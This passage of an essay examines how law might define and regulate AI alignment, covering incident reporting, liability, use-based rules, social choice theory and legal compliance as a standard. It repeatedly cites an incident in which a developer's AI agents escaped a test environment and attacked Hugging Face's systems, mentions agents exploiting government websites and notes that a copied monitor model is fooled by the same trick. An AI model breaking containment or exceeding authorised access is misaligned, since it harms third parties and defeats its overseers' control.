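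Even a rule for reporting incidents needs careful wording. Under Anthropic's definition, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have met that clause, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers any loss of control of a frontier model. That probably includes the attack, but the bill leaves an official to decide what "control" means. Lehane's more precise proposal would make developers notify the affected organisation when a model gets past its security without authorisation, during development or evaluation, and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to determine the agents' goals.

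Checkable rules can also lead companies to focus on the wrong things. Amodei says this has happened several times with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company sets a list of requirements in advance, he writes, it may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter and then find that the list left out some of the largest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Amodei proposes waiting to regulate a danger until it is well understood, but a new danger could cause harm in the meantime.

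### Medicines

American law requires drugs to be "safe and effective", a phrase that sounds as vague as "aligned", and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives it a precise meaning through a procedure. A company names the disease, the dose and the patients. It looks for toxic effects in small groups and then runs larger trials, which usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment and measure an outcome chosen beforehand. The FDA weighs the benefit against the side effects for that use, so a cancer drug can be "safe" with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

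A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the named disease. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, make this point with car crash tests, which copy common road accidents. Developers do not build a model such as GPT-4 for one task, and nobody knows all its uses when it is new, so testers do not know which failures to test for. AI with a narrow purpose is much easier to regulate. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that used AI, the first in 1995.

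Updates are a problem even for the approved devices. A pill's formula stays the same for years, but a developer may need to change an AI system to fix errors or suit new patients. The FDA has begun to explore plans under which its first approval also covers certain later changes. General-purpose models change in more ways, and an update can alter what a model does and how people can misuse it. The regulator must decide which changes are large enough to need a new licence. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model becomes "materially more capable" or its safeguards become materially weaker, but someone would still have to judge whether a change is material.

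Drug regulation is also slow. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, though researchers suspected that the agency had become faster by accepting weaker evidence. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole pipeline. A developer would have replaced a frontier model several times by then.

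An AI regulator could borrow the comparison group from drug trials. To test whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, testers could give two groups of amateurs the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. The difference in their results would show how much the model adds to a search engine and a library. Such a trial would give "dangerous" a definite meaning for one task and one kind of user. But criminals, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, try to cause harm and look for uses that the testers did not consider.

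### Aircraft

Amodei prefers to compare AI to aviation, which has a numerical safety standard. For large passenger aircraft, FAA regulation 25.1309 requires that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour.

Nobody could prove such a figure by flying the aircraft and waiting. If engineers observe *n* hours without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show one in a billion, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years in the air. Instead they measure the failure rates of individual parts and combine them. Suppose that an aircraft loses its steering only if three separate systems fail during the same hour, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent,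 the chance of losing all three is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Records from aircraft in service then show whether the assumed rates were right, and accident investigators look for causes that connected supposedly independent failures.

An AI developer cannot divide a model into parts with known failure rates. It can add a second model to monitor the first, but the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has. If the second model is a copy of the first, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other, so the second factor is close to one and the extra model adds almost no protection.

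Direct testing is more promising for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can run a model millions of times. Three million trials without a serious failure would support a limit of about one serious failure per million uses. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when tested. Attackers who deliberately search for failures undermine the first assumption. Operating data have a similar weakness, because a billion ordinary conversations provide little evidence about the rare user who wants to make a weapon. A new model may also behave differently from the one that produced the data.

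Aviation regulators make an exception for software and do not normally assign a failure probability to an aircraft's code. Instead, they accept a standard, DO-178C, that requires a stricter development process when an error would have worse consequences. For the most critical code, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check it. A trained model has no lines of code that implement each requirement, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. A legislature could write the risk limit in the table into law, but there would be no method from aviation for showing that a model meets it.

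### Whether anyone can carry out the checks

Guha and colleagues also identify institutional obstacles, in addition to these technical ones. They studied disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that advocates often chose a rule before establishing that it would reduce the harm they had in mind. Their example is the fear that chatbots would help people make pathogens. Guha and colleagues found pointers on Wikipedia much like those from chatbots that had alarmed researchers at MIT. If the main obstacles to making a weapon are getting laboratories and raw materials, licensing chatbots regulates the wrong thing.

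That comparison used far weaker models than those of 2026, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model would help. But it remains a good reason to regulate laboratory supplies too, and the companies have begun to support such regulation. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for a California bill that would make firms selling synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. The standards would apply whether a customer got a dangerous design from an AI model or from a library.

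Auditing lacks agreed standards. New York City passed a law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias, then twice delayed enforcement as people asked what an audit should contain. The final rule of April 2023 required auditors to calculate "impact ratios" by sex and by race or ethnicity, but disagreement continued. Guha and colleagues think that auditors told to check that a system "does not discriminate" would interpret the instruction in very different ways, but that a single required measure could miss other kinds of bias.

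Agreement on technical standards can take decades. American government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986, but the country's airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. Financial audits began in the mid-nineteenth century, and American regulators standardised them only after the crash of 1929. Standards for AI were still unfinished in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal rules. It found that the most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

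Supporters can reply that these delays are a reason to start now. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will act too late. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist, and would begin by requiring an outside opinion. Supporters can also point to Belgium, where more detailed rules for financial audits reduced errors and made auditors more independent, according to research that Guha and colleagues cite.

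The objections also apply to some clauses much more than others. A government can find out whether thieves can copy a model, or whether a company hid a break-in, without an agreed measure of fairness, but it needs agreed tests before it can refuse a licence. The case for narrow standards is strong at the top of the table and weaker towards the bottom, where Amodei's proposed power to block a release would have to operate.

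A law's definition of which companies it covers should be easy to update but hard to misuse, and these aims conflict. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6m on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency update the definition, because a legislature is too slow. But an agency could also use that power to target a company that the president dislikes, so Anthropic's proposal for a similar power includes procedural and judicial safeguards.

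### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but doubts that they can control the development of more capable models. Koonin, a physicist and former official at the US Department of Energy, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons programmes, which inspectors can monitor by looking for enrichment plants and measuring stocks of uranium. In Koonin's view, AI development is harder to monitor because people also use data centres to forecast the weather, published papers explain how to build a model, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

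Koonin gives two further reasons to expect evasion. Countries tend to abandon agreements that harm their interests, and an agreement to limit AI would leave them with less military power as well as less money. Restraint would also deprive the public of better diagnoses, new medicines and larger harvests, so voters would not support it for long. He concludes that slowing Western developers without slowing the others would let governments with different values and no accountability take the lead in AI.

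Koonin also sees limits to two domestic remedies. He thinks safety tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes fast. He finds bank-style supervision a more thoughtful proposal, but banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and cannot easily escape their supervisors, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use.

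The threat to leave may be weaker than he suggests. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres and the most advanced chips, and the United States already restricts exports of those chips to China. The developer would also want to keep its American customers, and a law could cover any company that sells to them. None of this would stop a foreign developer that never sells in America, so both companies also propose international measures. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with members, deny them to outsiders and coordinate safety rules. Lehane wants compatible international standards. Koonin expects narrow agreements to last longer, such as agreements on AI systems that design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems.

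He therefore objects mainly to the claim that domestic rules can control AI worldwide. The narrow proposals can do some good without achieving that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company running a test, and an American rule on containment could have applied to that company. Koonin would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a designated government body, though he warns that badly designed paperwork could become "compliance theater".

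His own remedy is harder to reconcile with the fear of political use. He sees merit in letting officials receive documents in confidence and demand changes before a problem becomes public. They might catch a danger early, but they could also use these private conversations to press a company about its model's politics without anyone outside knowing. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluator would publish a review and the agency might have to go to court, which would take longer but would give the company something to contest.

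## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of models

Koonin doubts that governments can control AI development. Even if they could, some writers would rather regulate how people use AI, because they do not think a model has a fixed level of safety that a law could measure. They would restrict particular uses of AI, strengthen the defences of likely victims, and make somebody pay for the harm that still happens.

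In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use phishing as an example. A phishing email may ask someone to open an attachment before a project deadline, as many honest emails do. The danger is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

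Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attackers do their damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would still test models before release, but to warn defenders about what attackers can now do rather than to find out whether anyone can misuse a model, since testers will always find that someone can.

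They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. The rise of AI agents since 2024 supports his view, because an agent that breaks into a company's server commits the harmful act itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts an email cannot tell whether it will be used in a crime.

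### Guardrails for each use

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible". They base this on DBOT, a system of AI agents they built to value shares in the style of Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor. Damodaran gives the same answer if he is asked to value a company twice in a day and there is no news, but DBOT often doesn't. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average, so if the average were $100 a share, about a third would be below $93 or above $107. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce this variation but could not eliminate it. Each new underlying model also changes DBOT's output in unexpected ways. For example, a model that OpenAI had made less sycophantic produced more pessimistic views of financial markets.

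Dhar and Sedoc would therefore have regulators decide how much a model's answers may vary in each use. Someone designing a house may welcome different suggestions, but a patient seeking mental health advice needs consistency. A financial product might have to disclose its expected variance. An AI companion might have to verify users' ages, detect users at risk and keep "boundaries around the relationship". They expect AI companies to develop compliance departments, as banks and brokers did after regulators fined many of them in the 1990s.

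An inspector could check a variance limit by asking a product the same question a hundred times. But a system can give the same wrong answer every time, and a figure for the middle two-thirds of its answers does not cover a rare disastrous one. Dhar and Sedoc open their article with Anthropic's agents illegally exploiting flaws in government websites, a problem that a limit on variance would not solve. Their "boundaries around the relationship" would leave an official almost as much to decide as the word "aligned" does, though only for one kind of product.

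### Resilience instead of control over releases

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about the dangers of government power in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A law requiring a licence for each new model would do the first two even if Congress passed it through the normal process.

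Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on models to keep growing. Rivals can match a leading model within months, and some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government determined to keep an ability away from criminals would have to restrict open models and even customers' access to closed ones, which would require a licensing system. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of these controls to say in advance how far the restrictions should go.

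The American government has overreached in this way before. The first draft of a Senate bill written after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials reversed the export restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

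Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could pay people to find flaws in software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help hospitals and power grids test their defences. These measures would help against attackers who don't use AI models, and would give officials no say over what models tell people. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. It warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI developed like earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

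Resilience takes time and competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is short of competence. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI needs exceptional treatment because dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer knowing. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain only a few months. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, so a short delay could support resilience without becoming a permanent licensing system.

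### Making companies pay

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people argued that the law already gives AI companies a reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that a company should not release a product it cannot control. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also supported outside safety auditors. He opposes general AI safety regulation but would accept more rules for particular products, such as robotaxis, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He objected to AI companies seeking relief from antitrust or product liability law.

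The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* describes a similar argument in a Washington Post editorial, which called AI models products and said that lawsuits and ruinous damages would make companies behave responsibly without regulation of the "unknowable future". Huang is not a neutral advocate, since Nvidia profits from the race to build larger models. Nvidia also bought Hugging Face in September.

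Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused their injury. The court asks whether a reasonable company would have taken a precaution that this one skipped. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. Let *B* be the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the resulting loss. The company was careless if

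*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose that properly sealing a test network costs $1m, and that an unsealed one has a 5% chance of letting AI agents do $100m of damage. The expected loss is $5m, which is more than the cost of sealing the network, so a company that left it unsealed was careless. A court must still estimate that probability, but it does so after an accident, when it can examine the company's logs and emails. Both sides can call experts, and the loser can appeal.

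A legislature could also impose strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm it causes regardless of how careful it was. The New York Times editorial board, in an article reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who must pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained or guarded it. Lawmakers applied the same standard to early aviation. But the board considers liability "incomplete" and also wants a federal commission to license new models.

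Courts have decided little about what the law requires of AI developers. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against developers, according to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* In one of the best known, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let her main claims proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The case therefore left that question unanswered for other developers.

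### Who would hold the power

A licensing law lets officials hold back a product before it has hurt anyone. Under liability law, an injured person can sue without an official's permission but must prove the injury. If a model called the president's tariffs misguided, the president would have no injury to show a court. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* supports sensible regulation in principle, but prefers liability because of who would probably run a regulator under the Trump administration. It concedes that the federal Justice Department might prosecute a company in the hope of a payoff for dropping the case, and relies instead on state prosecutors and private lawsuits.

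State prosecutors have political interests too, and many attorneys general must win elections. They choose which companies to pursue, and jurors' politics may affect what they consider reasonable. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that in autumn 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general asked a state court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would have produced something close to licensing. But the attorney general has to persuade a judge, and OpenAI can respond and appeal. Cato found these protections missing from the federal government's informal powers.

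Huang's position raises a similar difficulty. He told Klein that if AI companies truly could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone would have to decide whether a company had reached that point, preferably before any damage was done.

Private lawsuits can also affect what models say. FIRE, a free speech organisation, points out that a court acts as part of the government when it awards damages. It cites the case of two people who needed liver transplants after a book on mushrooms led them to eat poisonous ones. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that liability would deter people from sharing ideas. If courts give chatbots less protection than they gave this book, developers may stop their models from giving useful advice on medicine or household chemicals. This would make models more cautious but would not necessarily favour a party,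 so the danger differs from that of a president choosing which answers to punish.

### Large losses, internal tests and missing proof

A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to take care whenever the loss *L* is larger than its wealth. Suppose a precaution costs $10bn and lowers the chance of a $10tn disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $100bn on average, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $500bn would lose only $500bn in the disaster. The precaution therefore saves its shareholders just $5bn on average, which is less than it costs, and they would rather not buy it.

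Klein pressed Huang on this weakness, pointing out that legal liability had not stopped the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis, according to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*. Defenders of liability can propose criminal penalties for executives, who fear prison even when their company is bankrupt. Legislators could also require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear plants, though insurers have limited funds too. None of these remedies would help if a disaster left no functioning courts, and Klein thinks punishment would be useless once AI was out of control.

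Harm during internal testing is harder to address through rules on use than through liability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customer, so a law covering medical or financial products would have missed them unless it also treated testing as a use. As Klein reminded Huang, his advice not to ship an unsafe product would not have helped either. A victim may still have a fairly simple lawsuit, because the developer ran the agents itself and cannot blame a careless customer. Legal experts told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that a developer could be liable in such a case. A California nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the attack.

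Proof is harder when a model does something for the first time. Negligence depends on what a company could foresee, and many crimes require intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor, warned in the same report of "victims without perpetrators". This gap narrows with experience, since a developer can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a second escape of the same kind. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove foresight, but they still have to prove cause. The victims of a home-made pathogen, for example, would have to show that a chatbot's help had made a difference to someone who could also have used a library.

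Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The resulting records would give courts some of the evidence they need, but criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no such records. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that nobody yet understands well how to divide liability for misuse.

### When a duty on users lowers safety

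Rules on use often fall on companies that adapt someone else's general model, for example to screen patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a weak duty on these companies alone can make the finished product less safe than it would be without regulation.

Their model has two stages. The creator of a general model first brings its safety up to some level, *b*₀. A specialist then adapts the model and can raise its safety to *b*₁. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product, and each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. In a simple case where they split the revenue equally, their profits are

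creator: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

specialist: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

Without regulation, the creator does best by stopping at 0.25, and the specialist then raises the level to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The creator can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245 and its costs are 0.2401, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, a duty just above 0.375 would reduce safety the most, by almost a quarter. Below that level, the creator still earns more by investing, so the duty has no effect.

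Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two companies split revenue, some weak duty on the specialist will backfire in this way. They also show that if the law requires the creator to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a voluntary promise to meet these levels, because the specialist moves last and would profit from stopping short, so honest companies have a reason to ask for regulation.

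The proof assumes that safety is a single number, that customers pay more for it, that costs rise with the square of the effort, and that the specialist can add safety but never remove it. It also assumes that companies obey the law and that the creator would have invested something in safety anyway. The last assumption may hold for a medical product whose buyers care about errors. It is less plausible for protection against bioweapons, which most customers have little reason to pay for. A creator that spends nothing on safety cannot cut its spending further. The model also leaves out lawsuits after an accident. If injured patients could sue the creator as well as the specialist, the creator would have a reason to keep investing.

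The study therefore shows that such regulation can backfire, but not how often it does. A legislature could avoid this by requiring more safety than specialists already provide, but it would need to know how much they provide. It could also impose a duty on the model's creator, which would mean regulating models again.

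## Whether "alignment with human welfare" can be defined for law

Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number, which lets them calculate exactly when a rule makes a product worse. Nobody has such a number for human welfare. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and some of the things they value may not be measurable on a common scale. Even if each person could rank the options clearly, their rankings might not combine into one ranking for the population.

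### Disagreement and conflicting values

Some disagreements about welfare are about facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which typical people in rich countries overestimated extreme poverty and underestimated the share of the world's children who get vaccinated. Better information could reduce disagreements of this kind. It would not settle whether an AI system should help a terminally ill adult to die, because people who agree on every medical fact still disagree about that.

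Legislatures deal with such disputes by voting, and the losers usually obey the result without accepting that it is right. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who disagree about whether an act is moral often have a formal procedure for determining whether it is lawful. The one-line statute would lose that advantage by leaving the dispute to its enforcers.

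If an agency asked the public what it wants from AI, it might still have to choose between conflicting answers from the same person. Kazeev and Phan note that people say they value honesty in AI, yet reward agreement more than correction when they rate individual replies. Ratings would therefore favour a flattering model, even if the same people said in a survey that they wanted an honest one. Kazeev and Phan would go by what people want on reflection, but the agency would have to make and defend that choice.

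The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that genuine goods such as liberty and equality sometimes exclude one another, even within one person's judgement, and that no common measure shows how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose a 16-year-old tells an AI companion about suicidal thoughts and asks it to keep them secret. The companion could alert her parents, who might save her life, or keep her confidence, which might keep her talking. If the two options were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one of them, such as a slightly faster reply, would make it the better choice. But most people who were torn between them would still feel torn after such an improvement. Many philosophers take this as a sign that the two goods have no common scale.

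The law can still reach a decision. A legislature could require an alert whenever the danger seems immediate, much as some American states require therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. Courts weighing one right against another often ask whether a measure restricts a right more than its purpose requires. These procedures give people an answer they can predict and challenge, but they do not measure welfare. An inspector who certified the companion as "aligned with human welfare" would be presenting his own preference for safety or privacy as a test result. Berlin feared people who believed they had found the one correct ranking of values, because they could use it to justify almost any coercion.

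### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a country is deciding how chatbots should respond when someone asks how to stop taking antidepressants. A chatbot could answer in full, answer briefly and advise seeing a doctor, or refuse. These policies are invented, but the percentages below come from an example in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023).

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
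|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
| 45% | Warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| 25% | Refusal | Full answer | Warning |

The smallest group would leave medicine to doctors. But if a chatbot does answer, they think a brief reply is more dangerous than a full one, because it leaves out how to reduce the dose safely.

People prefer a full answer to a warning by 55% to 45%, a warning to a refusal by 75% to 25%, and a refusal to a full answer by 70% to 30%. Whichever option the country chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

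An official could exploit this cycle by setting the order of the votes, getting the policy he wants without anyone changing their mind. If the public first chooses between a full answer and a warning, and the winner then faces refusal, refusal wins. If the first vote is between a warning and refusal, the full answer wins. If it is between refusal and a full answer, the warning wins.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids every defect of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

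- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, that option comes higher in the group's ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting can produce a circle. The Borda count never does, but it breaks the condition about pairs. Here it gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. For every 100 people in the example, the warning gets 120 points, refusal 95 and the full answer 85, so the warning wins. If the official strikes refusal off the list, the full answer beats the warning by 55 to 45, so he can change the result by changing the list of options.

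AI developers already combine conflicting preferences, often without deliberately choosing a method. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer builds a scoring model from their choices and trains the chatbot to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, this process ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It favours answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. Some developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, which amounts to counting how many of these votes each answer wins, and by that count the three antidepressant policies would tie.

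### What Arrow's theorem means for a statute

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule can align AI democratically with everyone. He wants developers to disclose the rules they use, because two companies could collect the same ratings and still train models that behave differently. A legislature could easily draft such a disclosure requirement.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw a more hopeful lesson in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options and three well-known methods each produce a different winner. They see such disagreement as a reason to study the methods and choose one openly, giving up the condition about pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists have also moved beyond the pessimistic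 reading of Arrow.

Circles also disappear when people's preferences are similar enough. If the smallest group in the example preferred a warning to a full answer, everyone's preferences would fit along a line from full answer to refusal, and the warning would beat both alternatives. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) identifies the potential for circles as exactly what causes this kind of impossibility. Research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that public discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to such a line. However, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses a probabilistic model in which some circle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. A circle among bad answers does not matter if nearly everybody prefers an answer outside it.

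Arrow also allowed only rankings, which leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes that methods without a dictator become possible if people's welfare can be measured and compared. If a full answer might save some patients from dangerous withdrawal symptoms, while a refusal would only reassure people who never ask the question, most people would give the patients more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a method, under simplifying assumptions, for translating a chosen social objective into a model's settings. But somebody must first choose the objective, and comparing gains requires the common scale that Berlin doubted.

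Mishra's stronger claim, that no model trained democratically can respect everybody's private preferences, relies on a result by the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's example, a prude most wants nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than have a lewd acquaintance read it. The acquaintance most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the acquaintance does and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. Protecting personal choice can therefore produce a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

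The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. A chatbot can give different people different answers, so a law could avoid much of the difficulty by letting users choose and ignoring other people's distaste for their choices. It would still have to consider other people's safety, for example when a user asks how to poison a neighbour.

Legislatures can still settle on a single law when people's rankings conflict, as they already do for taxes and school curricula. Where nearly everyone ranks the same option first, as with refusing to help make a pathogen, all the voting methods described here give the same result. But on a contested question, an official who enforced the one-line statute could not claim merely to have applied the public's preferences, because he would also have chosen how to combine them.

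*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) observes that human welfare has risen over time without any agreed formula for it. The paper adds that this progress depended on slow institutions, which left room for error, and warns that advanced AI could reduce that room. This is a reason to prefer decisions that a court or legislature can quickly reverse.

### Obedience instead of welfare

A drafter could avoid these problems by replacing welfare with intent. A tester can give an AI agent a task and some limits, ask the operator what the instructions meant, and compare the answer with what the agent did. The EU's AI Act already mentions "alignment with human intent" in a recital, a part of the text that explains the law without creating duties.

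The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, could make "intent" more precise. Kolt and colleagues describe how this law limits an agent's authority, sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification, and determines when the agent may delegate work. Researchers could count how often an AI assistant exceeds its authority or, when instructions are unclear, spends a user's money without asking.

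However, the obedient soldiers and police that Patel fears would pass this test. A human agent such as a company director must obey the law even when a crime would benefit the shareholders, and a statute about intent would need a similar exception. It would also have to rank the people giving instructions.

### Holding developers to their own documents

Another possible standard is the document in which a company sets out its models' values, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A law could let each developer decide the contents and require only that it follow what it has published, so officials would have no say over the values. This would be a modest change, because consumer law already forbids false claims about products.

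Parts of these documents are precise enough to enforce. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, and the business's override the user's. A tester can check this by giving the model conflicting instructions. Other parts are much vaguer. Kolt and colleagues complain that OpenAI illustrates "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but gave little guidance on what to do when principles conflicted. Anthropic tried to address this in its 2026 revision.

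If an agency enforced the loose parts, it would have as much discretion as under the one-line statute, and developers would again have a reason to promise less. The law would also have to allow for occasional failures. A model that follows a rule in 99.99% of conversations would still break it 10,000 times a day if it had 100 million conversations daily. Requiring developers to publish failure rates for important rules, with penalties for false figures, would be more realistic than requiring perfect compliance.

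A company's public document may also differ from the one it uses. Kolt and colleagues would therefore give outsiders access to the working version and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Even with that access, nobody would be checking whether the document's values were good, so a company could write one that favoured its owner's politics and follow it faithfully.

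### Existing law as the reference

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers should design AI systems to obey laws written for people, whether or not those laws formally apply to software. An AI agent that trades shares would have to avoid insider trading, and one that builds websites would have to respect copyright. They call this legal alignment and stress that it would not replace regulation of developers.

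The main attraction of defining alignment as compliance with existing law is that legislatures and courts have already argued about the rules in public. Judges have applied them to thousands of real disputes and given reasons, which makes them far more detailed than any company's list of principles. When a legislature amends the law, the standard for AI changes too, without a new definition of alignment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two recent laws on frontier AI, already use this approach in one respect, because both refer to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

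A similar clause on computer crime could cover the attack on Hugging Face, since a person who broke into the company's systems would have committed an offence. But lawyers have not settled what criminal intent means for a model. A drafter could avoid the problem by describing the act, such as entering a system without permission, without requiring any particular state of mind.

The law does not cover many of the things people care about. A companion that flatters lonely users and discourages them from seeing friends might break no law, so Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for good behaviour. Where courts disagree about what a law means, a developer has to guess. Several countries' laws may also apply at once if the developer, server, user and person harmed are in different places. Perfect obedience can also cause harm, since a self-driving car that never exceeded the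 speed limit would not speed even to get a dying passenger to hospital.

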